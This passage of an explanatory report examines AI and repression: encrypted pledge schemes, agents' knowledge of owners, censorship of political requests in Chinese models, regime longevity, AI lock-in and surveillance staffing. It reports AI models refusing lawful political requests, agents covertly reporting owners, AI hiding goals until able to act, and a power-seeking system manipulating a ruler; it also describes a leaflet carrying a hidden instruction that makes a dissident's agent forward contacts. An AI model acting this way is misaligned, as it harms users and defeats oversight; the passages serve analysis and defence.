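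The trustees never need to reconstruct *s*. The first calculates 10*R* and the second calculates 13*R*. Twice the first result minus the second is 7*R*, which is *sR*, and this opens the pledge. To require any five of nine trustees, the organisers would use a higher-degree curve instead of a line.

Somebody also has to count the pledges while they are still encrypted. Each pledge can carry an anonymous credential, which proves that the sender is eligible and has not pledged before, without revealing who the sender is. Once the trustees have 1,000 valid pledges, they decrypt them all. The encryption ensures that at least five of the nine trustees must cooperate to do this, but it doesn't make them wait for 1,000 pledges. Five dishonest trustees could open the list after ten, so the trustees should live in different countries. Cashman outlines a similar system that uses existing parts, but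 says that somebody still has to build and audit it.

If the petition fails, the trustees can delete their shares. This would not protect a copy of the encrypted pledges that the police had already made, because a large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to recover *s* from the public point. Pledges that might be dangerous for decades therefore need a post-quantum method.

Private matching, a related technique, lets two phones find the items their lists share while hiding the rest. Each phone turns each item on its list into a point on an elliptic curve and multiplies it by its own secret number. The phones swap the results and multiply what they receive by their own secrets, so each item ends up multiplied by both. Identical items give identical results, and the others look random.

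Matching phones by their owners' opinions would help the police identify dissidents, because an officer could enter "I would join a strike" and learn the answer of every phone he contacted. Matching is safer for checking whether someone vouches for both of two strangers. Suppose everyone gives a random code to each person they meet and trust. Two strangers whose phones both hold Awa's code then know that Awa trusts them both. A software persona that has never met anyone would have no codes to match.

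### Fake participants and false organisers

The easiest way for a state to attack a pledge system is to submit fake pledges. If a strike needs 1,000 pledges before the names are revealed and the police submit 990, only ten real people have to sign before they are exposed, without the support they expected.

Organisers who need 1,000 genuine supporters and expect at most a share *f* of the pledges to be fake can raise the number of pledges required to 1,000 / (1 − *f*). This follows from a formula in Cashman for signers who repudiate the statement as soon as it appears.

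| Largest share of fakes | Pledges required |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 30% | 1,429 |
| 50% | 2,000 |
| 90% | 10,000 |

The higher threshold applies even if no fakes turn up, so the police can make an action much harder to launch just by making people expect infiltration. No threshold is safe unless something limits the number of fakes.

Requiring a national identity number would limit ordinary cheats to one pledge each, but the government issues those numbers and could make false pledges with its civil servants' numbers or invented ones. Requiring members to vouch for new ones in person works better, because each false member has to persuade a real one face to face. It also slows recruitment, as it does for encrypted groups.

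The police could also run the petition and collect the names themselves. Cashman calculates how sure a signer must be that the organisers are genuine. If *h* is the harm from a leak, *d* is the expected benefit of signing a genuine petition, and signing has no other downside, the required confidence is *h* / (*h* + *d*). If a leak would harm a professor twice as much as signing would benefit her, she needs to be 67 per cent sure. If the harm is 100 times the benefit, as it might be for someone who could go to prison, the signer needs to be 99 per cent sure. Pledge systems are therefore hardest to launch where dissenters face the harshest punishment, which is also where they need them most.

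Even a perfect system eventually publishes a list of names. Cashman writes about employers and universities, which cannot easily dismiss half their staff, and warns that the method offers no such protection if the opponent can punish each extra signer as easily as the last. A police force that can arrest 500 people a day could arrest 1,000 signers in two days. Against a state like that, the threshold would have to be in the hundreds of thousands.

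An anonymous count might be more useful there. The same encryption could certify that 200,000 eligible people had supported a statement without revealing who they were. This would weaken preference falsification, because people who reject the government would learn how many others do. They still would not know whom to meet, and the government would certainly call the count fake.

### What the agent knows about its owner

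A useful agent has to see most of what its owner does, so it may hold a more complete record of her life than any informer could have compiled, including drafts she never sent.

Police who seized the phone would get the agent's record of its owner's life. Disappearing messages limit how many messages a phone stores, but an agent that wrote a 200-word summary of each day would fit ten years of summaries in under 5 megabytes. The police could also read the summaries faster than the original messages.

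If a dissident's agent runs on a company's computers, a court order may be enough for the authorities to get its data. The company may have the agent's conversations, its files and its notes about its owner, while Signal could give a grand jury little more than the dates when an account was created and last connected.

Agents also give hackers a new way to attack dissidents, because an agent reads text written by strangers and can mistake instructions in that text for its owner's. A police officer could send a dissident a leaflet with a hidden instruction to forward the dissident's contact list. Developers have made this attack harder but have not eliminated it.

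The agent may also be designed to report its owner. Ball quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar of Johns Hopkins University, who calls today's language models "narcs" and warns that they "could just as easily be snitches as well." The threat reports from Anthropic and OpenAI show that such reporting is technically easy. Both companies used their access to users' conversations to expose state surveillance, but a company that answers to a police state could use the same access to find critics. Users would probably not notice that they had been reported, though they do notice when a model refuses a request.

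Dissidents can reduce these risks by giving each tool as little access as possible. A tool that translates leaflets does not need a contact list, and one that gives legal advice does not need to remember last month's questions. An agent that works like the capable personal assistants companies advertise is more dangerous to someone the police are looking for, because it holds more information about them.

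### Remote models and models at home

Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a dilemma for activists choosing a model. American companies keep most of the strongest models on their own servers, so an activist who uses one has to send the company her data, and the company can raise the price or close her account. Many of the most widely available open-weight models come from Chinese firms, which reveal little about the training data or the restrictions built into the models.

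An open-weight model running on a dissident's own computer sends nothing to anyone and keeps working when the government cuts off the internet, as Iran's did in January. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models. A model that far behind is good enough for most of the tasks in this section, such as translating a leaflet or sorting testimony.

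But few people could run the strongest open-weight models at home. A model consists of numbers called parameters, each of which takes up about half a byte when compressed. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary laptop has. One with a trillion, the size of some of the strongest open models, needs about 500 gigabytes. A model that runs on an ordinary laptop is therefore likely to be much more than four months behind.

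A movement could share a large machine, in line with a principle from the 2025 Harvard workshop that movements should control their own AI infrastructure as far as possible. A server abroad would be beyond the reach of the local police, but it would hold many activists' requests in one place, and a blackout would cut off everyone who relied on it.

### What Chinese models refuse to help with

A model that runs at home can still have its maker's censorship built in. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models for this: four from American companies, four from Chinese companies (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), and two small open-weight models, one from each country.

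They wrote 216 political requests, all for lawful and non-violent activities. Some asked for help expressing an opinion and others for help organising people. Half supported the government and half opposed it. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The table gives the percentage of English-language requests that each group of models refused outright.

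| Models | About China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place | Organising people | Expressing an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Small open-weight | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the place names to Chinese ones, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

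Chinese models were especially reluctant to help people organise, even in favour of the government. They refused 53.7 per cent of requests to mobilise government supporters, compared with 23.6 per cent of requests to express support. Chinese censors have long treated organising as more dangerous than criticism, but the models drew this distinction less sharply, refusing 42 per cent of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. Three of the four Chinese models could nonetheless tell criticism from organising, and correctly labelled 95 per cent of such criticism as not mobilising anyone when asked to classify it.

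Censorship was harder to notice in Chinese, where the models evaded 23 per cent of political requests, for instance with heavily qualified advice, compared with 2 per cent in English. A user who receives a vague answer may not realise that the model is withholding a better one. Liu and colleagues describe the Chinese-language results as preliminary.

The study cannot show what caused the refusals. Chinese law requires AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, but training data and general caution could also contribute. The study also cannot show how much of the censorship is in the model itself and how much is in the companies' online services, which would not affect a downloaded copy. Many refusals disappeared when the prompts were reworded. A group of dissidents with a skilled engineer can train an open-weight model until it stops refusing, just as a government can, but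 restoring facts that the model never learned is harder.

American models are only a partial alternative for Chinese dissidents. They refused almost a quarter of the requests about China, but none of the same requests when they were about a foreign democracy.

An AI model can be biased even if no one deliberately censors it. Chenoweth notes that Russian-language writing about the war in Ukraine differs in tone and vocabulary from Ukrainian writing, so a model may repeat one side's version depending on the language of the question. Asking the same question in several languages is an easy way to catch this.

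### Equal access from unequal positions

Even if a government and a group of dissidents could use the same models at the same price, the government would learn more because it can read many more people's messages. Based on the earlier figures for message length and cost, a group of 200 people could have a small model read everything its members wrote for 8 cents a day, but they would learn only what they already knew. Reading a whole country's messages would cost the government $20,000 a day and show it who else might join the group.

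The government also controls things that dissidents' tools depend on. It can shut off the internet, ban a service or stop publishing video that embarrasses it. It can also tolerate more mistakes, because its false alarms mostly harm other people, whereas one mistake by a dissident's agent could put its owner in prison. These differences would remain even if everyone had better models.

Cevallos, who helps run an AI programme at CANVAS, an organisation that trains non-violent activists, accepts that states will always have more money, data and computing power. He still expects skill and adaptability to matter more than raw capability, and points out that weaker movements have beaten strong states. His examples show activists doing useful work with AI, but none shows AI changing the outcome of a struggle with a government. Chenoweth and colleagues call for rigorous tests of whether these tools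 help movements, and planned a first evaluation for autumn and winter 2026.

Lack of training may be a bigger obstacle for dissidents than the quality of the models available to them. Cevallos writes that activists often wait a year or more after a technology becomes widely available before they get the resources to counter its misuse. A year is three times the estimated lag of open-weight models. In a CANVAS survey, 97.1 per cent of respondents wanted to learn more about using AI in their work, but they were CANVAS's own activists and partners, so other dissidents may be less keen.

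AI could also weaken the groups it is supposed to help. Participants at the 2025 workshop worried that if movements automated routine jobs, such as phoning supporters, they would train fewer organisers, because newcomers learn to organise by doing those jobs. Some practitioners were surprised by how willingly people talked to their chatbots, even knowing that they were not human. But members of a movement that will face the police need to trust each other, and talking to a chatbot does little to build that trust.

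Exiles probably gain the most from AI tools. They can use the strongest models without hiding, the police where they live are not looking for them, and much of their work is translating, publishing and sorting evidence. The Xinjiang Victims Database, for example, gathers testimony in several languages that volunteers once had to read and enter by hand. Dissidents inside the country gain less, because the tools that would help them most also need the most access to their private lives.

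## Whether repression could win for good, and what would tip the balance

Governments and their opponents can use many of the same AI tools, but governments gain more from them. If that advantage grew large enough, a government might never lose power. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The state can read nearly everything its people say and write.
2. It can use what it reads to find opponents before they organise.
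3. It can punish them without relying on soldiers, police or officials who might refuse.
4. No foreign army, rival state or supplier will break it from outside.

Therefore no opposition can ever remove it.

No government meets all four conditions today. States can read unencrypted messages cheaply, but not encrypted ones. Software is much better at finding people who complain than people who will organise. It can cancel a train ticket but cannot run a prison. Better AI could change any of this, so a good reply to the argument can't depend on the weaknesses of current software.

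But even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because the premises leave out the rulers. Leaders can turn on each other, and a new leader can decide to govern differently.

### Why Stalin's and Mao's systems softened

The economist Bryan Caplan examined totalitarian governments, which try to control almost every part of life, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's government, but Stalin and Mao faced no serious threat at home and ruled until they died. Caplan argued that their systems changed because of the leaders who followed them. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms grew out of his control.

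Popular anger does not explain these changes well. Communist rule was most secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan thinks senior officials lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A government can prevent this by cutting off contact with other countries, but it then stops learning from them and falls behind.

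He therefore concluded that better surveillance would make it easier to root out dissent but was unlikely to make totalitarian governments last longer. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid. He was more worried about technology that could solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans to expose secret sceptics in the party, genetic screening for obedience, or drugs that kept a dictator alive. He also worried about a world government, because its officials would have no freer country to compare it with.

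Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. He admitted these were guesses. The United Nations has had 193 members since 2011, so by his estimates the world is still near the low-risk end of that range.

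Language models weaken one step of his reasoning. He thought surveillance would do little to expose sceptics inside the party, but software can now search every official's messages for signs of doubt. It would probably still miss the most important sceptics, because people who reach the top of such a party have spent decades hiding any doubts, and careful ones don't put their doubts in writing.

### A successor that does not age

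More advanced AI might solve the succession problem. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe how an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years. They assume AI that can do any mental work a human can and that reliably pursues the goals it is given.

The founders would record their goals in great detail, for instance by storing an AI system that could answer questions about what they would have wanted. They would keep copies in many places and use error correction to repair any damage. AI systems would then do the work of government, while other systems regularly compared them with the stored originals and reset any that had drifted. The regime would not need to choose an heir or rely on new generations of officials to keep believing in its goals.

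Storing the goals is relatively easy. If ten sites each had an independent 1 per cent chance of losing their copy in any year, and the institution replaced lost copies annually, all ten would fail in the same year about once in 10^20 years, which is billions of times the age of the universe. It would be much harder to build AI that keeps to its goals, or to gain enough power that no outsider could attack. The paper argues only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one.

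Forethought applies the idea to coups, arguing that someone who seized power with AI could use it to pursue their goals far into the future. If AI progress were very fast, the leading country might also gain a large enough advantage for its new ruler to control the rest of the world. Nick Bostrom raised a similar possibility with Caplan, who replied that no country could keep a breakthrough to itself for long enough. So far he seems to be right, since the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the leaders in 2026. But a few months could matter much more if AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

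*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview written for people choosing careers, gives the problem a lower priority than others because a permanent regime requires several unlikely steps, including dominating a large part of the world and then entrenching itself. If there were five independent steps, each with an even chance, the chance of completing them all would be about 3 per cent. But the steps are probably not independent, because AI good enough to win a war could also help with governing afterwards, so the true chance could be well above what multiplying the steps suggests.

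### How long autocracies have lasted

Past autocracies give a starting point for judging these claims. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) records 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by the rules that decide which group a country's leaders come from, so Iran's monarchy and the Islamic Republic count as two. Together the regimes account for 4,587 years of rule in that period, or about 16 years each. This average understates how long regimes last, because some began before 1946 and others were still in power in 2010.

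How long autocracies last depends partly on their type. In a 1999 study, Geddes found that military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, personal dictatorships about 15 and single-party regimes about 23. Beatriz Magaloni's *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* builds on Geddes's finding that party-based autocracies are the most resilient of the three. Ruling monarchies and communist governments last longest in comparisons that count them separately.

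An average life of 23 years means that roughly one such regime in 23 falls each year. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime would need a yearly risk of about 0.07 per cent, less than a sixtieth of that rate. Surveillance would have to remove almost every cause of collapse.

Repression can last much longer than any one regime. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell were replaced by another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. A new dictator can inherit a working surveillance system, including its cameras and files, so AI could keep people under repression for generations even if it did little to help any particular ruler stay in power.

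### Coups and quarrels at the top

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by force or under public pressure between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32, and public pressure to democratise 30. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Mass dissent, counting both uprisings and public pressure, accounts for about a fifth of the total.

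Suppose a single-party regime faced threats in these proportions. If AI removed the threat from the public and changed nothing else, the regime's average life would rise from 23 years to about 29. If AI also prevented coups, the average would rise to about 190 years. This is a rough illustration, because dictators often fall while their regimes survive. The threat may also have shifted from coups towards mass revolt since the late 1980s, as Feldstein argues. Even so, a ruler who wants to stay in power permanently has at least as much reason to monitor his ministers as his citizens.

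Watching the elite is also easier if disloyalty is more common there than in the general population. If 100 of a ruler's 2,000 most senior officials were disloyal, a 99 per cent accurate test would find 99 of them and wrongly flag 19 others, so 84 per cent of its accusations would be right. But the ruler would have trouble building a test that good, because he would have few past plotters to train it on. The officials who run the system could also protect themselves from it.

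AI could also make the ruling group less stable. Magaloni argues that regular multiparty elections strengthen a ruling party's bargaining position against the dictator. Party regimes also tend to last, which suggests that sharing power helps keep allies loyal. A dictator with machines to do his allies' work would have less reason to share power, so his government would look more like a personal dictatorship, a type that has historically been shorter-lived. But Geddes and colleagues find preliminary evidence that countries are less likely to become democratic after the fall of a leader with wide personal power, such as Muammar Gaddafi in Libya.

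### Old age, poverty, war and imported chips

AI has not yet solved the problem of succession for autocrats. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin are both in their seventies, and no current AI system can take over from either. AI can help a ruler vet candidates for loyalty, but he cannot check what his heir does after he dies.

Economic failure is harder to assess. *Democracy and Development*, by Adam Przeworski and others, concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues object that the book measured unbroken periods of autocracy, so it showed only that crises do not bring democracy. One dictator could still replace another in a crisis. AI might reduce this danger by making the economy richer, and strikes would do less harm if machines did most of the work. But the rulers of a richer economy could still make bad decisions. In January 2026, Iran's currency was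 collapsing even though the country had plenty of surveillance equipment.

Of the ways a regime can fall, domestic surveillance protects least against war, because a foreign army does not need the population's support. Military AI could help a dictator defend himself, but his enemies could have it too. Better intelligence software would not help a ruler who refuses to believe its warnings, and Caplan notes that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Defeat does not necessarily free the population, since Geddes and colleagues found that regimes that end violently are less likely to give way to democracy.

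Dependence on foreign suppliers gives outsiders some influence, but many suppliers are themselves autocracies. Up to 80 per cent of the cameras used in Russia in 2024 were Chinese products sold under Russian brands, according to Global Voices. The campaign group Article 19 found that Iran's internet controls rely heavily on Chinese technology. Iran also acquired FindFace, a Russian facial recognition system. China has little reason to cut off either country over repression.

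Western suppliers matter more for advanced chips. Global Voices cites a report that researchers at Moscow State University are developing AI for drones and cryptography with Chinese and American chips bought on the grey market, along with open Western AI technology. Export controls therefore raise the price and slow the work but don't stop it. Open-weight releases have largely ended dependence on foreign suppliers for models.

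AI therefore protects a regime most against mass protest and coups. It might eventually solve the problem of succession, but it protects much less against war or a ruler's own mistakes.

### Why Harari thinks dictators should worry

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that AI threatens dictators. His first reason is that dictators rule by fear, and police cannot frighten a chatbot that criticises the government by threatening its family. This seems the weaker half of his argument, because a government can retrain a chatbot or switch it off. The Chinese models that refused most requests for help with political activity in China suggest that companies can build in a good deal of obedience.

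His second reason is that a dictatorship concentrates power in one person, so an AI system seeking power would need to manipulate only that person. He imagines a ruler whose security software wakes him at night to warn that the defence minister is planning a coup. The ruler may be dead by morning if he ignores the warning, but if he has the minister killed, he is letting the software decide who holds office.

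Harari compares this with the Roman emperor Tiberius, who retired to Capri and relied on Sejanus, the commander of his guard, for news from Rome. Sejanus used this position to destroy his rivals, but Tiberius eventually had him executed. According to the ancient historian Josephus, a relative of the emperor had warned him through a trusted messenger. This second source of information saved Tiberius, and a ruler who replaces his advisers with one system loses any such source.

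An engineer or security chief who controlled the software could invent plots, even if the software had no ambitions of its own. Forethought notes that researchers have already shown that AI systems can hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it. A ruler would struggle to test for a hidden goal, particularly if the only people who understood the system were the ones he suspected. The surveillance would outlast the ruler in any case, so Harari's argument should worry dictators more than it encourages dissidents.

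### Slower change in democracies

Surveillance could also do lasting damage in countries that keep holding elections. Voters can change a law once enough of them change their minds, but Penney and Schneier, writing on Schneier on Security, doubt that minds would change if nobody could break the law first. In Gallup's polls, support for legal marijuana rose from 12 per cent of Americans in 1969 to 70 per cent in 2023, and during most of that time millions of people were breaking the law without being caught.

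Personal contact probably explains part of this. If 2 per cent of people live in a forbidden way and let their acquaintances know, and each person has 150 acquaintances, 95 per cent of the population will know at least one of them. If fear of detection cuts that 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, only 14 per cent of the population will know one. Most people would then know of the practice mainly through the law and the news.

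Perfect enforcement could make bad laws unpopular faster, but only if the police treated everyone alike. If cameras fined everyone who broke a foolish rule, including judges and ministers, voters might soon want to repeal it. But Tokson warns that surveillance which records every minor offence would give police grounds to arrest almost anyone, so they could choose their targets for political reasons. Influential people would then seldom feel the effects of the rule and would have little reason to change it.

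Governments already shame people automatically for minor misconduct. Schneier on Security describes Lao Duan, a Chinese man who lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at a major junction, and a large screen showed his face, name and identity number with a message that he was untrustworthy.

### Half a million names

How much a surveillance state can do with its information depends on how many people that takes. In a country of 50 million with 5,000 dissidents, the 99 per cent test from the earlier example would flag about 505,000 people, including 4,950 dissidents.

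If officers spend ten days investigating each person and work 220 days a year, the state needs about 23,000 officers for a year. That is far fewer than the roughly 284,000 people a secret police on the Stasi's scale would employ in this country.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | People flagged | Staff needed for a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 505,000 | 23,000 |
| Ten times as many dissidents | 549,000 | 25,000 |
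| The test finds only half the dissidents | 502,000 | 22,800 |
| The test wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000, not one in 100 | 55,000 | 2,500 |
| Officers spend one day on each case | 505,000 | 2,300 |
| The state jails everyone flagged, without investigation | 505,000 | 126,000 |
| Software bans everyone flagged from travelling or making payments | 505,000 | About 60 |

The figure for prisons assumes, as before, one guard on duty for every 20 prisoners. The figure for automatic bans assumes that one person in 20 appeals and that an official spends half a day on each appeal.

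The number of dissidents and the share of them the test finds hardly affect how many staff the state needs. False alarms and the time spent on each case matter much more. Reducing false alarms requires better evidence about people, which may not exist, but the state can reduce the time per case simply by choosing a different penalty. Prison takes more than 2,000 times as much staff time per case as an automatic ban. Staff time per case is therefore the most important input.

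The state could also cut the work by having a larger model read the suspects' chats first. It would then need about 450 officers if the model's errors were independent of the first test's, and about 5,000 if a fifth of the false alarms came from wrong records that both the model and the test relied on.

Automatic bans would be politically damaging because about 99 per cent of the people banned would be innocent. If each person had 150 acquaintances, nearly four people in five would know at least one victim. Iran's trouble with its dress code suggests that a government cannot easily punish that many people for long. But it could make the bans mild or temporary, or apply them only in the week before a planned protest. If it could keep all half a million suspects from reaching the capital, it would not need to know which one per cent were dissidents.

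### Signs to watch

Six conditions would make repression much easier or harder, and outsiders can measure each of them at least roughly.

| Condition | What to measure | Late 2026 | Policies that act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the state can read | Share of chats and backups that only their users can open | EU rules on voluntary scanning exempt encrypted chats, but talks on permanent rules continue; China bans Signal | No compulsory scanning; encrypted backups by default |
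| Staff needed per case | Officials employed per 1,000 penalties | Almost none for travel bans; thousands for arrests and prisons | A human decision before each penalty, and a right of appeal |
| Limits on buying and keeping data | Whether police need a court order to buy data; time until deletion | US agencies can buy bulk data; Mali keeps intercepted messages indefinitely | Court orders for purchases; fixed deletion dates |
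| Device security | Price of an unknown flaw that opens a phone | Last widely reported prices, from 2024: $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone | Longer software support; sanctions on spyware firms |
| Who can run strong models | How far open-weight models trail the best | About four months | Access for several independent bodies |
| Supplier refusals | Refusals that governments fail to overturn | Courts split over the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic | Legal limits on what governments may buy |

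The capacity calculation suggests that staff time per case is the most important thing to watch. A law that required an official to examine the evidence for ten days before each ban would raise the number of staff needed to ban everyone on the list from about 60 to 23,000. If the law required only an official's signature, and each took one minute, about five people could sign all 505,000 orders. Reformers should therefore ask how much time officials spend on each decision, as well as whether a human makes it.

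Tokson proposes rules of this kind for the United States, based on the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Police could search recorded video after someone reported a crime, but only for places and people with an obvious connection to it. Courts or legislatures could limit this to serious crimes and stop software from generating its own crime reports. Police robots would never be allowed to use deadly force to protect themselves, and local civilian boards could decide which offences AI may police. He wants courts to assume from the start that governments will use these systems widely and aggressively, because a court may have little power left once an automated police force is in place.

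Schneier on Security calls for strong limits on tracking and data retention, bans on facial recognition, and action to break up powerful alliances between governments and technology companies. American law has moved slowly. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill requiring agencies to get a court order before buying personal data if they would need one to obtain it by other means, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended.

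The price of phone security flaws is a useful sign of how hard phones are to hack. AI should lower the price by finding flaws and raise it by fixing them. Demand also affects the price, so a rise could mean that phones are safer or that more governments are buying. A steep fall would be clearer evidence of danger, because a state could hack phones on a much larger scale at $50,000 per flaw than at $5 million.

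Access to strong models is the one condition where it's unclear whether more or less of it helps dissidents, since activists and security services both rely on open-weight models. Restricting these models now would not remove the copies that governments already have. Forethought focuses on the opposite danger, that a few people might have sole access to far better systems, and wants developers to share those systems with several independent groups. Sharing them would protect a democracy against a coup but do little for dissidents in a country whose government chose the groups.

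Most of these policies need a legislature or a court that can overrule the police. Where neither exists, outsiders can still limit how much the state can read by designing apps and phones that are secure by default, and they can restrict sales of spyware and chips. Anastasopoulos and Lian also want democracies and civil society groups to publicise the failures of authoritarian surveillance, such as the red codes in Henan, so that people stop believing the systems know everything. This should help where people overestimate the state's abilities, but it could mislead them where the software works well enough for a government that doesn't mind errors. The publicity should therefore also explain what the systems can do.

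80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that the world spends only $10 million to $100 million on problems somewhat related to preventing permanent totalitarian rule.
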